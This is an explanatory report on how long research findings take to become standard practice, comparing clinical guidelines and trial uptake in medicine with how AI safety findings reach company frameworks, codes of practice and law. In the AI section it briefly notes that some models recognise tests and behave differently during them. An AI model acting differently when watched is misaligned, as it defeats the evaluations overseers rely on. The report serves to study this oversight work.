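# How quickly AI safety findings become standard practice, and what medicine's experience with clinical guidelines shows

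## The steps from a research finding to routine practice in medicine and AI

In medicine, a trial may show that a treatment saves lives, but patients benefit only once doctors prescribe it, and the finding first passes through journals, reviewers, expert panels and hospital committees. For half a century, health researchers have published concerns about how long this takes. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) follows a similar path. An experiment may reveal a better way to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but the public benefits only when the companies that build such models change their tests. The record for AI safety is short and patchy, so it makes sense to look at medicine first.

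In health care, the field that studies this delay is implementation science, which examines why people do or do not use proven practices in ordinary working conditions. Eccles and Mittman (2006), in *Welcome to Implementation Science*, the editorial that opened the field's journal, wrote that the field should find methods to promote the uptake of research findings and should study the behaviour of professionals and organisations. Trials test whether a treatment works, while implementation research, as *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 1)* explains, looks for the factors that affect its uptake. Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues (2025), in *So what?*, use the common term "know-do gap" for the difference between what people know they should do and what they actually do.

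### From a trial to the bedside

Suppose a cheap tablet prevents many wound infections if patients swallow it the evening before an operation. To test it, hospital researchers apply for money, wait for an ethics committee to approve the plan, recruit patients, give half of them the tablet and the other half a dummy pill, and count infections. Slow recruitment can add years to such a trial. If the tablet is a new medicine, a regulator must also license it, and a health service or insurer must agree to pay for it.

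The team then writes a paper and sends it to a journal, whose editors and outside reviewers decide whether to publish it. If the journal rejects the paper, the team submits it to another and waits again. Researchers with a disappointing result have less reason to persist, and some never publish.

One trial rarely settles a question, so other researchers carry out a systematic review, in which they find, select and assess all the studies on the question using rules they set in advance. If the only study is one small trial, the reviewers can conclude little until somebody repeats it.

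Their review goes to a panel of clinicians and other experts convened by a medical society or national body to write a clinical practice guideline. The guideline recommends care based on a review of evidence and the panel's judgement. The members rate the evidence, most often with a system named GRADE, and then debate whether the benefit justifies the harm and the cost. Panels work to a timetable, so a trial that appears a month after the panel finishes may have to wait for the next edition.

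Each hospital has to turn national advice into a local protocol, which means that pharmacists order the tablets, managers find money and somebody changes the admission form. A senior surgeon who doubts the trial can stall all of this. The last step depends on the nurse on the evening before the operation, who may be busy, may not have heard of the protocol, or may judge that the patient is an exception.

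Part of the difficulty is that people involved in different steps have different incentives. Brownson and colleagues describe health researchers as having strong incentives to publish and win grants but few to spread their results outside science. Clinicians have little time and want something that improves care soon.

The steps also don't always happen one after another. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) drew the process as a set of overlapping tracks, because laboratory work often continues during trials, and a treatment can stall until researchers go back and do more of the earlier work. They chose 11 kinds of event to trace a treatment through the tracks, from the research proposal to its adoption as standard practice.

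### From an experiment to a rule for AI companies

In AI, most of these steps take place at or around frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

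Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A finding like this may come from a frontier developer, a university, a government institute or an independent testing group. Outside researchers need the developer's cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can require special access to the model. The developer may also replace the model before an outside team has finished studying it.

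AI researchers usually post their papers online without waiting for a journal, which avoids a long delay but means reviewers haven't checked the work first. A company's own staff may make the same discovery and tell only their colleagues. The company can then act on it within days, but its competitors don't learn about it.

The finding first becomes a rule inside a company. Staff may change an internal procedure, for example by adding a check for signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested. Or they may change the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Many of these frameworks use "if-then" rules, such as adding security measures and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers can propose such a change, but the decision belongs to executives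 or an internal review panel, who may hesitate because a new test costs money and may delay a release while a rival releases its model without the test.

The next step beyond a single company is a code of practice. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, providers of general-purpose models can follow such a code to show that they meet their legal duties. Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, organises the drafting and may invite the companies to take part. Independent experts wrote the present code, and signing it is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Negotiation among so many parties takes time. The Commission must then judge whether the text is adequate, and each company must decide whether to sign.

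A standard is more formal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines it as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated, voluntary use. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested in support of EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The regulation requires consensus, which a few determined objectors can delay, and only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt a standard.

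Law is the only step that binds companies whether or not they agree, and it requires a majority of legislators. Legislators sometimes require what companies already do. California's legislators recorded in their bill that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Under the bill, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

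The steps also do not always come in this order. In Europe, the law entered into force in 2024, and the code followed in 2025 with details on how companies could comply.

In AI, unlike in medicine, no step requires anyone to collect all the studies on a safety question, rate them and put the result to a panel before a company or a legislature writes a rule. The nearest thing to a guideline may be the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (an agent should have no more access than its task needs), and states that the evidence behind them varies considerably in maturity. A frontier AI developer may also run the experiment, write the procedure and then decide whether its own model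 has passed, whereas a surgeon rarely sits on the panel that writes the guideline for surgeons.

### Writing a rule and following it

Both chains include two kinds of event, codification and adoption. Codification means writing a finding into a document that sets out what practitioners should do, such as a guideline, company procedure, standard or law. Adoption means that practitioners do what the finding recommends, whether or not anyone has codified it. Either can happen without the other, though codification is easily mistaken for proof of adoption.

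Doctors adopted the antipsychotic drug olanzapine before a national guideline recommended it. According to Hanney and colleagues' history of the drug, it had been on sale in Britain for years before the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes national guidelines for England, recommended it in 2002. The gap arose because NICE had only recently begun to publish clinical guidelines, not because doctors were reluctant to use the drug. Using the guideline to date the drug's arrival in practice would therefore give a date years too late.

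In AI, by contrast, a written commitment can exist without the practice it describes. Several companies have made voluntary safety commitments in writing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found companies fulfilled some measures more than others.

Adoption is also much harder to observe in AI than in medicine. A health service can count prescriptions, but frontier developers run their test procedures in private, there are no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks, and the public often has only the framework document to go on. Adoption is also hard to observe in firms that use AI. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which examines the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, starts from the premise that a well-known framework may still have little effect on how an organisation governs its systems.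 *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) argues that there are plenty of frameworks but that evidence of how they function when teams use them is missing. Many of the dates available for AI safety therefore show when a practice was codified, not when it was adopted.

### Naming the start and the end

A translation lag is the time between two stated points on the way from a finding to practice, and the number is meaningless without them. For example, suppose researchers testing a tablet enrolled their first patient in March 2010 and published in September 2014. A national panel recommended the tablet in March 2018, and by September 2022 half of eligible patients were receiving it.

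| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the trial | National guideline | 3.5 years |
| National guideline | Half of eligible patients receive the tablet | 4.5 years |
| First patient in the trial | Half of eligible patients receive the tablet | 12.5 years |

Every row is correct, so a health minister could cite 3.5 years as evidence that the system is fast, and a critic could cite 12.5 years as evidence that it is slow. The lag also depends on the choice of "half" as the threshold, since the tablet might not reach nine patients in ten until 2030. If some hospitals began using it in 2016 because of the paper alone, their lag from guideline to practice is minus two years.

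Researchers who measure real lags also have to choose where to start and stop measuring. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) point out in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* that a study that stops measuring at the guideline will underestimate the lag where doctors are slow to follow it, and overestimate it where they were already using the treatment. Hanney and colleagues calculated the lag for British restrictions on smoking from two starting points, the first evidence that smoking causes illness and the first evidence on second-hand smoke. The estimates behind the popular claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice cover different stretches of the process, which the single figure obscures.

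In AI, one possible starting point for measuring adoption time is an internal result that nobody outside the company has seen. The endpoint could be a sentence in a safety framework, a test that staff run on every new model, or the day a law takes effect. A claim such as "the industry took two years to respond" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies both points.

### Delay that protects and delay that only costs time

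Morris and colleagues argued that some of the lag between a research finding and routine practice is useful, because it goes into making sure that a treatment is safe and effective. They found that writers on the subject tend to treat all of it as waste. They distinguished the time a task needs from waiting that adds nothing, and said policymakers should find out which lags are beneficial and which are unnecessary.

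It can be hard to tell delays that protect patients from those that only waste time. The difference is clear when a trial team takes time to watch for side effects, or when an approved protocol waits six months for a committee to meet. But a panel that waits for a second trial can look idle even though the wait may spare thousands of patients a treatment that worked only by chance in the first. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, observe that nobody has established the optimal pace. They expect speed to suit low-risk measures with strong evidence behind them, and they see a use for "strategic delay" where people need time to clarify or adapt a practice. As a warning against haste, they cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when some doctors gave patients ivermectin before there was mature evidence on it.

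In AI safety, too, adopting a standard too late or too early can do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For child safety and image-based abuse, it describes the science as comparatively mature and lists standardisation and adoption among the binding constraints, so delay in those areas seems harmful. But if a legislature writes a particular test into law, nearly every model may score close to the maximum within a few years, and the test would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

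In both medicine and AI, some parts of the delay protect people and others only delay the benefit, and the total length doesn't show which are which. The tablet's trial took four and a half years from first patient to publication, while researchers checked whether the tablet did harm. After the guideline came out, the tablet took another four and a half years to reach half of the eligible patients, and during that time at least half of them went without a treatment that the panel had already recommended.

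## Measuring the lag in medicine and where the 17-year figure comes from

The best-known estimate of medicine's delay is 17 years from research to practice. Balas and Boren calculated it in one paragraph of a six-page yearbook article, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). They argued that health care was badly prepared to absorb a fast-growing medical literature, and devoted much of the article to computer systems that might help.

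### Nine practices and a straight line

Balas and Boren chose nine practices and, for each one, found the year of a landmark trial and a recent figure for the percentage of eligible patients receiving the practice. They divided that percentage by the number of years since the trial to get an average yearly rise. The mean across the nine was 3.2 percentage points. At that pace, use climbs from zero to 50 percent in 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years.

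| Practice | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year of report) | Points per year | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving (thrombolytic) drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
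| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Test for hidden blood in the stool | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |

The last two columns are calculated from their figures, assuming each rate of use dates from the year of the report it came from. The nine rates of increase average 3.2, which matches their average, and the fastest is more than five times the slowest.

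Balas and Boren averaged the practices' adoption speeds and calculated a single time from that average. Calculating a time for each practice and then averaging the times gives 20 years, because slow practices count for more. Five of the nine practices were still below 50 percent adoption, so their times to 50 percent are projections.

The calculation is accurate only if nobody used a practice before its trial came out. Suppose 20 percent of doctors already used a practice before the trial and 60 percent used it 15 years later. The true rise is 2.7 points a year, but dividing 60 by 15 gives 4. For a real example, Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, date the first conclusive trial of the stool test for bowel cancer to 1993, but by Balas and Boren's figures 17 percent of people were already having the test in 1992.

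The calculation also assumes that use rises by the same amount every year. Khan and colleagues report that in 1987, 30 percent of American women aged 50 to 74 had had a recent mammogram. The share passed 50 percent in 1992 and levelled off from 1998.

### From 15.6 years to 17

The 15.6 years start when the trial is published. Balas and Boren split them into two parts. Evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, a figure they took from earlier studies, and practitioners take the remaining 9.3 years to act on it. The 17-year total also includes the year or so between a paper's submission to a journal and its publication.

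Nearly all of the 6.3 years comes from *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992), which measured how far expert advice on heart attacks had trailed the trials. Antman and colleagues used cumulative meta-analysis, pooling all the trials of a treatment again each time a new one appeared, to find the year in which the combined evidence first became convincing. They then read review articles and every edition of the English-language general medical textbooks to see what experts were recommending at the time.

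Rennie and Chalmers (2009) quote Antman and colleagues' results in *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Pooled trials could have shown that thrombolytic drugs worked 13 years before more than half the experts recommended them. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the gap was 10 years. A meta-analysis of those drugs appeared four years into the gap, and most reviewers took another six years to recommend routine use. Antman and colleagues also found that some experts kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or could do harm.

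The 13 years start in the year when the evidence would have been convincing if anyone had pooled it, so they include the time it took for someone to do that. They end with written advice, not a change in what doctors prescribe.

Morris and colleagues, whose 2011 review covered 23 papers on time lags, objected that Balas and Boren had used the bottom of a range of 6 to 13 years, and calculated that using the top would raise the total from 17 years to 23. But the total would stay the same, because Balas and Boren got their 9.3 years by subtracting 6.3 from 15.6. If evidence takes longer to reach the textbooks, the remainder shrinks by the same amount. The weak part of the estimate is the 15.6 years, which depends on the straight line.

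### How the number spread

The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an American report on the quality of health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years. A later National Academies slide presentation includes the more striking claim that it takes 17 years to turn 14 percent of original research to the benefit of patients. The 14 percent is what remains after successive losses of 18, 46, 35 and 50 percent, for reasons such as inconsistent indexing in databases (0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.14). Balas and Boren drew on studies of subjects as different as liver disease and the effects of cocaine in pregnancy, so the percentages don't follow any one set of findings from start to finish.

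Other researchers reached 17 years by measuring something else. Morris and colleagues list a study of newborn care that traced papers back through four generations of citations and found lags of 13 to 21 years, with 17 for three of the five advances. They also list a book on the drug industry that gave 17 years as the upper limit on the time from discovery to sale. Of the 23 papers, only Balas and Boren's measured the lag all the way to use in practice. Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement on 17 might come partly from the limits of citation indexes and people's memories, which make longer lags hard to measure.

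Their review seems to have made the number more popular. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020), the idea spread considerably in the years after it appeared. That paper describes the 17 years as beginning when research starts, whereas Balas and Boren counted from when a finished paper reached a journal.

Economists need to estimate the lag because the return on research spending depends on how soon the benefits arrive. Morris and colleagues report that the health gains from British cardiovascular research gave an annual return of 13 percent if the lag was 10 years and 6 percent if it was 25.

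*Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (2014) illustrates how researchers estimate such a lag. The 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines had a mean age of 8 years. The team added about 7 years for the time from funding to publication and from recommendation to use, for a total of 15 years. Nearly half the total is therefore an estimate for periods that the guidelines don't cover. The age of a cited paper is also an imprecise measure of delay, because panels keep citing old papers, one of them 88 years old in this case, long after acting on them.

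### Later measurements

Some later studies measured the lag from dates instead of estimating it with a straight line. Hanney and colleagues examined seven treatments and programmes in heart disease and mental health. They counted the years from when somebody had defined a treatment and selected it for testing until a concerted national roll-out in Britain. The lags ran from 18 years for early-intervention services for schizophrenia to 54 years for smoking reduction.

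Hanney and colleagues measured each stage only up to the start of the next one, so that overlapping work didn't count twice. For example, a study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, began in 1984 and reported in 1991. The stage counts as five years because the next one began in 1989, with the first randomised trial. They chose their cases partly because they expected to make quick progress with them, and they warned against generalising from seven cases.

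Khan and colleagues repeated Balas and Boren's analysis for cancer prevention and screening in the United States, based on the year when each practice actually passed 50 percent use. Two of the five practices they studied concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer.

| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Use passed 50% | Years from study to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
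| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV test alongside a smear test | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |

Measured from publication, the average lag is 15.4 years in Khan and colleagues' study and 15.6 years in Balas and Boren, so there is almost no improvement. Khan and colleagues round their figure to 15 and call it a marginal improvement on 17, but the 17-year figure is not counted from publication.

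The choice of landmark study can change the measured lag by a decade. Khan and colleagues measure the mammography lag from a 1971 paper, while Balas and Boren used a 1982 paper that reported 10 to 14 years of follow-up. Starting from the later paper would cut the lag from 21 years to 10. There were also no reliable national figures on use of the combined HPV and smear test, so the date for its uptake comes from two studies, in Minnesota and Maryland.

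An average for the whole population also hides large differences between groups. Bowel cancer screening reached 50 percent of non-Hispanic white Americans in 2005, 50 percent of Black Americans in 2008, and 50 percent of Hispanic Americans only in 2018, 25 years after the trial.

A German study, *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025), covers only the time before a guideline recommends a treatment. While building a search tool for guideline panels, the researchers used software to match trial records with cancer guidelines. They found 22 treatments that the German oncology programme recommended for the first time in updates from 2022 to 2024. On average, the recommendation came nine years after the first human trial began, and the longest lag was 20.8 years.

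The average lag from publication to recommendation was 1.7 years when the panel relied on a phase III trial, the large comparison that usually comes last in testing a drug, and 3.0 years when it relied on smaller, earlier trials. The lag varied widely, from almost 12 years for one trial to less than zero in a few cases where the panel recommended a treatment before the trial's results were published.

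These lags are much shorter than those in the heart-attack textbooks, but the sample is small and comes from one specialty in one country. It also consists mainly of drugs, because the software could not match many other treatments with enough confidence. Producing a guideline can take two years by itself. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* (2025) found that German guidelines with a version for patients had a median of 25 months between the panel's literature search and publication.

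| Study | Start | End | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antman and colleagues | Pooled trials could have shown a benefit | More than half of experts recommend the drug | Two kinds of heart-attack drug | 13 and 10 years |
| Balas and Boren | Publication of landmark trial | 50% use | Nine practices | 15.6 years, partly projected |
| *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* | Research spending | Health gain | 4,407 papers cited in 22 guidelines | 15 years, of which about 7 estimated separately |
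| Hanney and colleagues | Treatment selected for testing | National roll-out in Britain | Seven case studies | 18 to 54 years |
| Khan and colleagues | Publication of landmark study | 50% use | Five cancer-control practices | 13 to 21 years, mean 15 |
| Borchert and colleagues | First human trial | German guideline | 22 cancer treatments | Mean 9 years |
| Borchert and colleagues | Publication of trial | German guideline | The same 22 treatments | Mean 1.7 years (phase III) or 3.0 years (earlier phases) |

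### Findings that never reach practice

Most of these researchers began with practices that had already reached a guideline or wide use, and looked back to see how long that had taken. A finding that doctors never took up has no end date, so it can't be included, and the average comes out too short. Khan and colleagues, for instance, left lung cancer screening out of their 15-year average. Its guidelines were recent, and the limited data suggested that fewer than 5 percent of eligible people were being screened.

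Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive, can correct for this. Suppose researchers follow ten trials, and four enter guidelines after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Three others are recent and have been followed for only 5 years without entering a guideline. The last three have not entered one after 10 years. Averaging only the first four gives a lag of 5 years.

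A time-to-event analysis keeps all ten. It treats the six trials that are still waiting as censored, meaning that their lag is unknown but longer than the time observed so far. The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, updates the share of trials still waiting each time one reaches a guideline:

- At 2 years, 9 of the 10 trials are still waiting, a share of 0.90.
- At 4 years, 8 of those 9 are still waiting, and 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80.
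- At 5 years, follow-up of the three recent trials ends, which leaves five under observation.
- At 6 years, 4 of the 5 are still waiting, and 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64.
- At 8 years, 3 of the 4 are still waiting, and 0.64 × 3/4 = 0.48.

The median lag is 8 years, when the share of trials whose findings are not yet in standard practice falls below half. The estimate includes the three recent trials for as long as they were observed and requires no guess about what happened afterward.

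Hecht, Blümle and colleagues (2025), in *Investigator-initiated versus industry-sponsored trials*, applied the method to 691 randomised trials from public registries, following each one forward from the day it started. They counted a trial as having influenced a guideline if the guideline cited it in the main text or cited a systematic review that had included it. By the end of August 2019, 22 percent of the trials had influenced a guideline, and the team censored the rest at that date. About a third had not produced a scientific article, so a study that began with published papers would have missed them.

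The other 78 percent were not all wasted. Some had ended less than three years before the cut-off, and others may have given panels nothing they could use. But a disappointing result can still matter. One trial in the sample, which gave strong evidence against using a balloon pump in patients whose circulation fails after a heart attack, influenced 15 guidelines.

Censoring also works poorly for a finding that has no chance of adoption, because the method treats it as still waiting. If a better drug replaces a treatment before any panel recommends it, no panel will ever recommend it. Statisticians call the replacement a competing event, and it requires a different calculation.

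*Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a reusable version of the method. The researchers plan to start with 159 reports of trials in chronic kidney disease, all of drugs that prompt the body to make red blood cells. For each report, they will find the earliest date the results were publicly available, whether in a journal, a preprint or a trial registry. They will then trace citations forward to the first recommendation that used the results. Comparing reports from four periods, from before 2000 to after 2019, may show whether the lag has shortened in this one field.

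However, Alper and colleagues took all 159 reports from the evidence behind an existing guideline, so the first study will include no reports that are still waiting to reach a recommendation. They acknowledge this and leave the correction for survivor bias to later uses of the method. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, listed no results from the study in early December 2026.

### What survives of the 17-year claim

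Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti want their colleagues to stop quoting the 17-year figure. For *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, they looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren. Of these, 77 cited it for the 17-year figure and another 28 for the general point that implementation takes too long.

They object that the original article gives a more varied picture than the slogan, and that its data predate smartphones and social media and come from a time when implementation research had few of its present methods and support organisations. They add that a single number makes a contested, political process look linear.

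They are right that the article can't support a general rule. They are even a little generous in describing the 17 years as an average of several studies, because Balas and Boren added up estimates for successive stages. The argument from the article's age is weaker, because it doesn't show that adoption has become faster. HPV vaccination took 14 years to reach half of American adolescents, and it reached that level in 2016, when smartphones were already common. The short German lags suggest that panels can now act quickly on cancer trials, but they cover only the time until a recommendation and don't show how many patients received the treatment.

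The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the five cancer-control practices Khan and colleagues dated took between 13 and 21 years to go from the landmark study to use by half of eligible people. All five concern prevention or screening, and all five did reach that level of use. Khan and colleagues had hoped to include cancer treatments, but the guidelines changed too quickly for them to track how many patients received each treatment.

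## What doctors did after particular trials reported

To see how doctors responded to a particular trial, which an average lag doesn't show, researchers can count prescriptions or operations before and after it reported. Hospitals already keep these counts for billing and patient records.

### Separating a trial's effect from an existing trend

Comparing average use before a trial with average use after it can mislead, because use may have been rising anyway. Suppose 20 percent of patients receive a drug in the first month, and the share rises by one point a month for two years. A trial reports halfway through but has no effect on prescribing. Average use is still 12 points higher in the second year than in the first.

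An interrupted time series analysis allows for the trend. In its common form, segmented regression, researchers fit one straight line to the points before the result and another to the points after it:

use at time t = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T)

Here T is the date of the result, and A is 0 before that date and 1 after it. Use starts at a and climbs by b each month. The coefficient c is the jump in use when the trial reports, and d is the change in slope afterward. In the example b is 1 and both c and d are 0, so the estimated effect of the trial is zero.

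The method can't separate the effects of two events that happen on the same day, and a change in how hospitals record a treatment can look like a change in how often they use it. Researchers also have to choose T. They can set it in advance to the date of the result, or use a statistical test to find the date when the trend changes, which may be years before or after the trial.

### Dexamethasone in British hospitals

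RECOVERY was a British trial of several possible COVID-19 treatments at once. According to Knowlson and Torgerson's *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (2020), its researchers began recruiting nine days after they submitted their protocol, and within 81 days they had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals. One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used against inflammation since the 1960s. The researchers assigned 2,104 patients at random to receive it and 4,321 to usual care alone. These death rates come from the patient counts in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*:

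| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29% | 41% |
| Oxygen only | 23% | 26% |
| None | 18% | 14% |

The benefit was large for the sickest patients. Because the treatment might harm patients who needed no oxygen, doctors could follow a simple rule of treating only those who needed oxygen.

The researchers announced the result on 16 June 2020. The same day, England's Chief Medical Officer sent an alert advising clinicians to consider dexamethasone for hospital patients on oxygen or a ventilator. MHRA's *Dexamethasone in the treatment of COVID-19*, the drug regulator's notice of the alert, added that no shortage was expected. The government had been stockpiling the drug since March and had 200,000 courses ready, as Medical Xpress reported in *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately*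 (2020). NICE and the World Health Organization (WHO) published their recommendations on 3 September, 11 weeks after the alert.

Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked the use of corticosteroids, the family of drugs that includes dexamethasone, in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5 percent of patients on oxygen received one. Taking 16 June 2020 as the starting point, the team estimated an immediate jump from 29 to 49 percent. Use then rose until October, when it levelled off, and by January 2021 the share was 75 to 80 percent.

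These figures are probably a little high. The records don't give the reason for each prescription, so the figures include some patients who took steroids for another illness, such as asthma.

Whether this was fast depends on the comparison. In 2022 the team called it rapid, citing the 17-year average. But in October 2020 many of the same researchers had sent the government's scientific advisers a paper titled *Delayed adoption of corticosteroids as standard of care for hypoxic patients*, which estimated that 55 percent of patients on oxygen had received a steroid. That was a poor result after several months for a cheap drug that reduced deaths and was already in stock.

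Uptake also varied with age and pregnancy. Among patients with moderate or severe illness, 87.5 percent of those under 50 received a steroid, compared with 70 percent of those aged 80 or over. The gap remained after Närhi and colleagues adjusted for severity and other illnesses and, in a smaller group, for frailty. They suggest that doctors may have worried about confusion and delirium, which steroids can cause, but they couldn't tell whether the gap reflected sound judgement or unfair treatment. Only 54 percent of pregnant women received a steroid, compared with 88 percent of other women of similar age. Guidance on steroids in pregnancy was limited and kept changing.

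Some critics objected that the RECOVERY team had announced the result before peer review. In Singapore, MOH-ACE's *Should dexamethasone be used for COVID-19?* (2020), a rapid review dated 24 June, noted that local experts advised against widespread use until a peer-reviewed journal had published the details. The journal article appeared on 17 July and differed only trivially from the first announcement. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that the early announcement saved about 260 lives in Britain in the first month.

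Their estimate assumes that every eligible patient received the drug from the first day, and that none would have received it otherwise. If use rose by only the 20 percentage points that Närhi and colleagues measured at the announcement, the estimate is closer to 50. Announcing results early also risks spreading figures that turn out to be wrong, and outside doctors had few details to check until the team posted a full preprint on 22 June.

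### A guideline that changed 45 times

In the United States, the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC set up a committee in March 2020 that could change treatment guidelines without the usual approvals. *A learning health system approach to the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCreary, Kip and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked at 22 hospitals. The committee reviewed new trials, preprints and press releases every week or two and issued 45 versions of its guideline in about 15 months. Technical staff built the recommendations into the electronic records, so the software guided doctors as they prescribed, and local pharmacists had to approve every COVID-19 drug.

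Dexamethasone use among patients on oxygen rose steeply around the date of the preprint and did not rise again when the journal published the paper. From mid-June, when the second wave of patients began, at least 80 percent of those on oxygen received a steroid. These doctors seem not to have waited for peer review.

The study is weaker evidence about what caused the rise. Some of its authors ran the programme, and it had no comparison hospitals. The press announcement came six days before the preprint, so weekly figures cannot separate their effects, and the 22 hospitals were admitting only about 30 to 60 COVID-19 patients a week at the time. Dexamethasone use also rose in hospitals outside the programme. *Trends in COVID-19 cases and clinical management* reports that in hospitals serving American military veterans, the share of all COVID-19 inpatients, including those who needed no oxygen,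 who were given the drug rose from 3.7 percent in March to 52.4 percent in August.

The committee's influence is easier to see with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug it recommended against using except in trials. Fewer than 6 percent of UPMC's COVID-19 inpatients received it, while many other hospitals were giving it to half of theirs.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine had acted against the covid-19 virus in laboratory tests, and a few flawed studies of patients received heavy publicity. On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use. *Use of repurposed and adjuvant drugs in hospital patients with covid-19* (Prats-Uribe, Sena and colleagues, 2021) draws on the records of 303,264 inpatients in four countries. More than half of those admitted in March and April received the drug. The share ranged from under 2 percent in one group of Chinese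 hospitals to 85 percent in one group of Spanish hospitals.

RECOVERY then compared 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine with patients on usual care and found that the drug did not reduce deaths. The team announced this 11 days before the dexamethasone result, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug on 15 June.

Doctors took up hydroxychloroquine without good evidence, and most had stopped prescribing it before the best evidence arrived. American use fell from almost 50 percent of inpatients in March to about 7 percent in May, according to Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*. Use fell as researchers and regulators warned of side effects and WHO halted the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial over safety concerns.

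The enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine also hindered research on other treatments. By August 2020, more than 250 registered trials were testing the drug, and they competed with trials of other treatments for money and patients.

### Six surgical trials in England

Outside an emergency, the record is more mixed. Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical implementation gap*, searched 655 studies from a British public research programme for surgical trials with a clear message for practice. They found six that they had not already studied, and tracked the operations in English hospital records from as early as 2001 until 2020. Unlike the dexamethasone team, they estimated from the data when each trend changed. They then asked 25 people, including surgeons, general practitioners and trial authors, to explain graphs of the trends.

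| Trial | Finding | What happened in England |
|---|---|---|
| FOOD (feeding after a stroke) | A tube through the nose is better than one through the abdominal wall | Use of abdominal tubes began to fall in 2013, eight years after the result |
| EVAR 1 (swelling of the main artery) | Fewer patients die within 30 days if surgeons repair the artery from the inside | Repair from the inside rose rapidly, then declined from 2016 |
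| KAT (knee replacement) | Resurfacing the kneecap is better value, though patients fare the same | Resurfacing was already rising before the trial reported |
| REFLUX (acid reflux) | Surgery is better than continued medication | Operations fell from 2008 |
| REACTIV (varicose veins) | Surgery is better than conservative treatment | Traditional surgery fell from about 95% of procedures to 10% |
| CLaSS (varicose veins) | Laser treatment is better than surgery or foam injections | A treatment outside the trial, using radiofrequency heat, became the most common |

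Practice moved in the direction of the findings in the first three trials and not in the other three.

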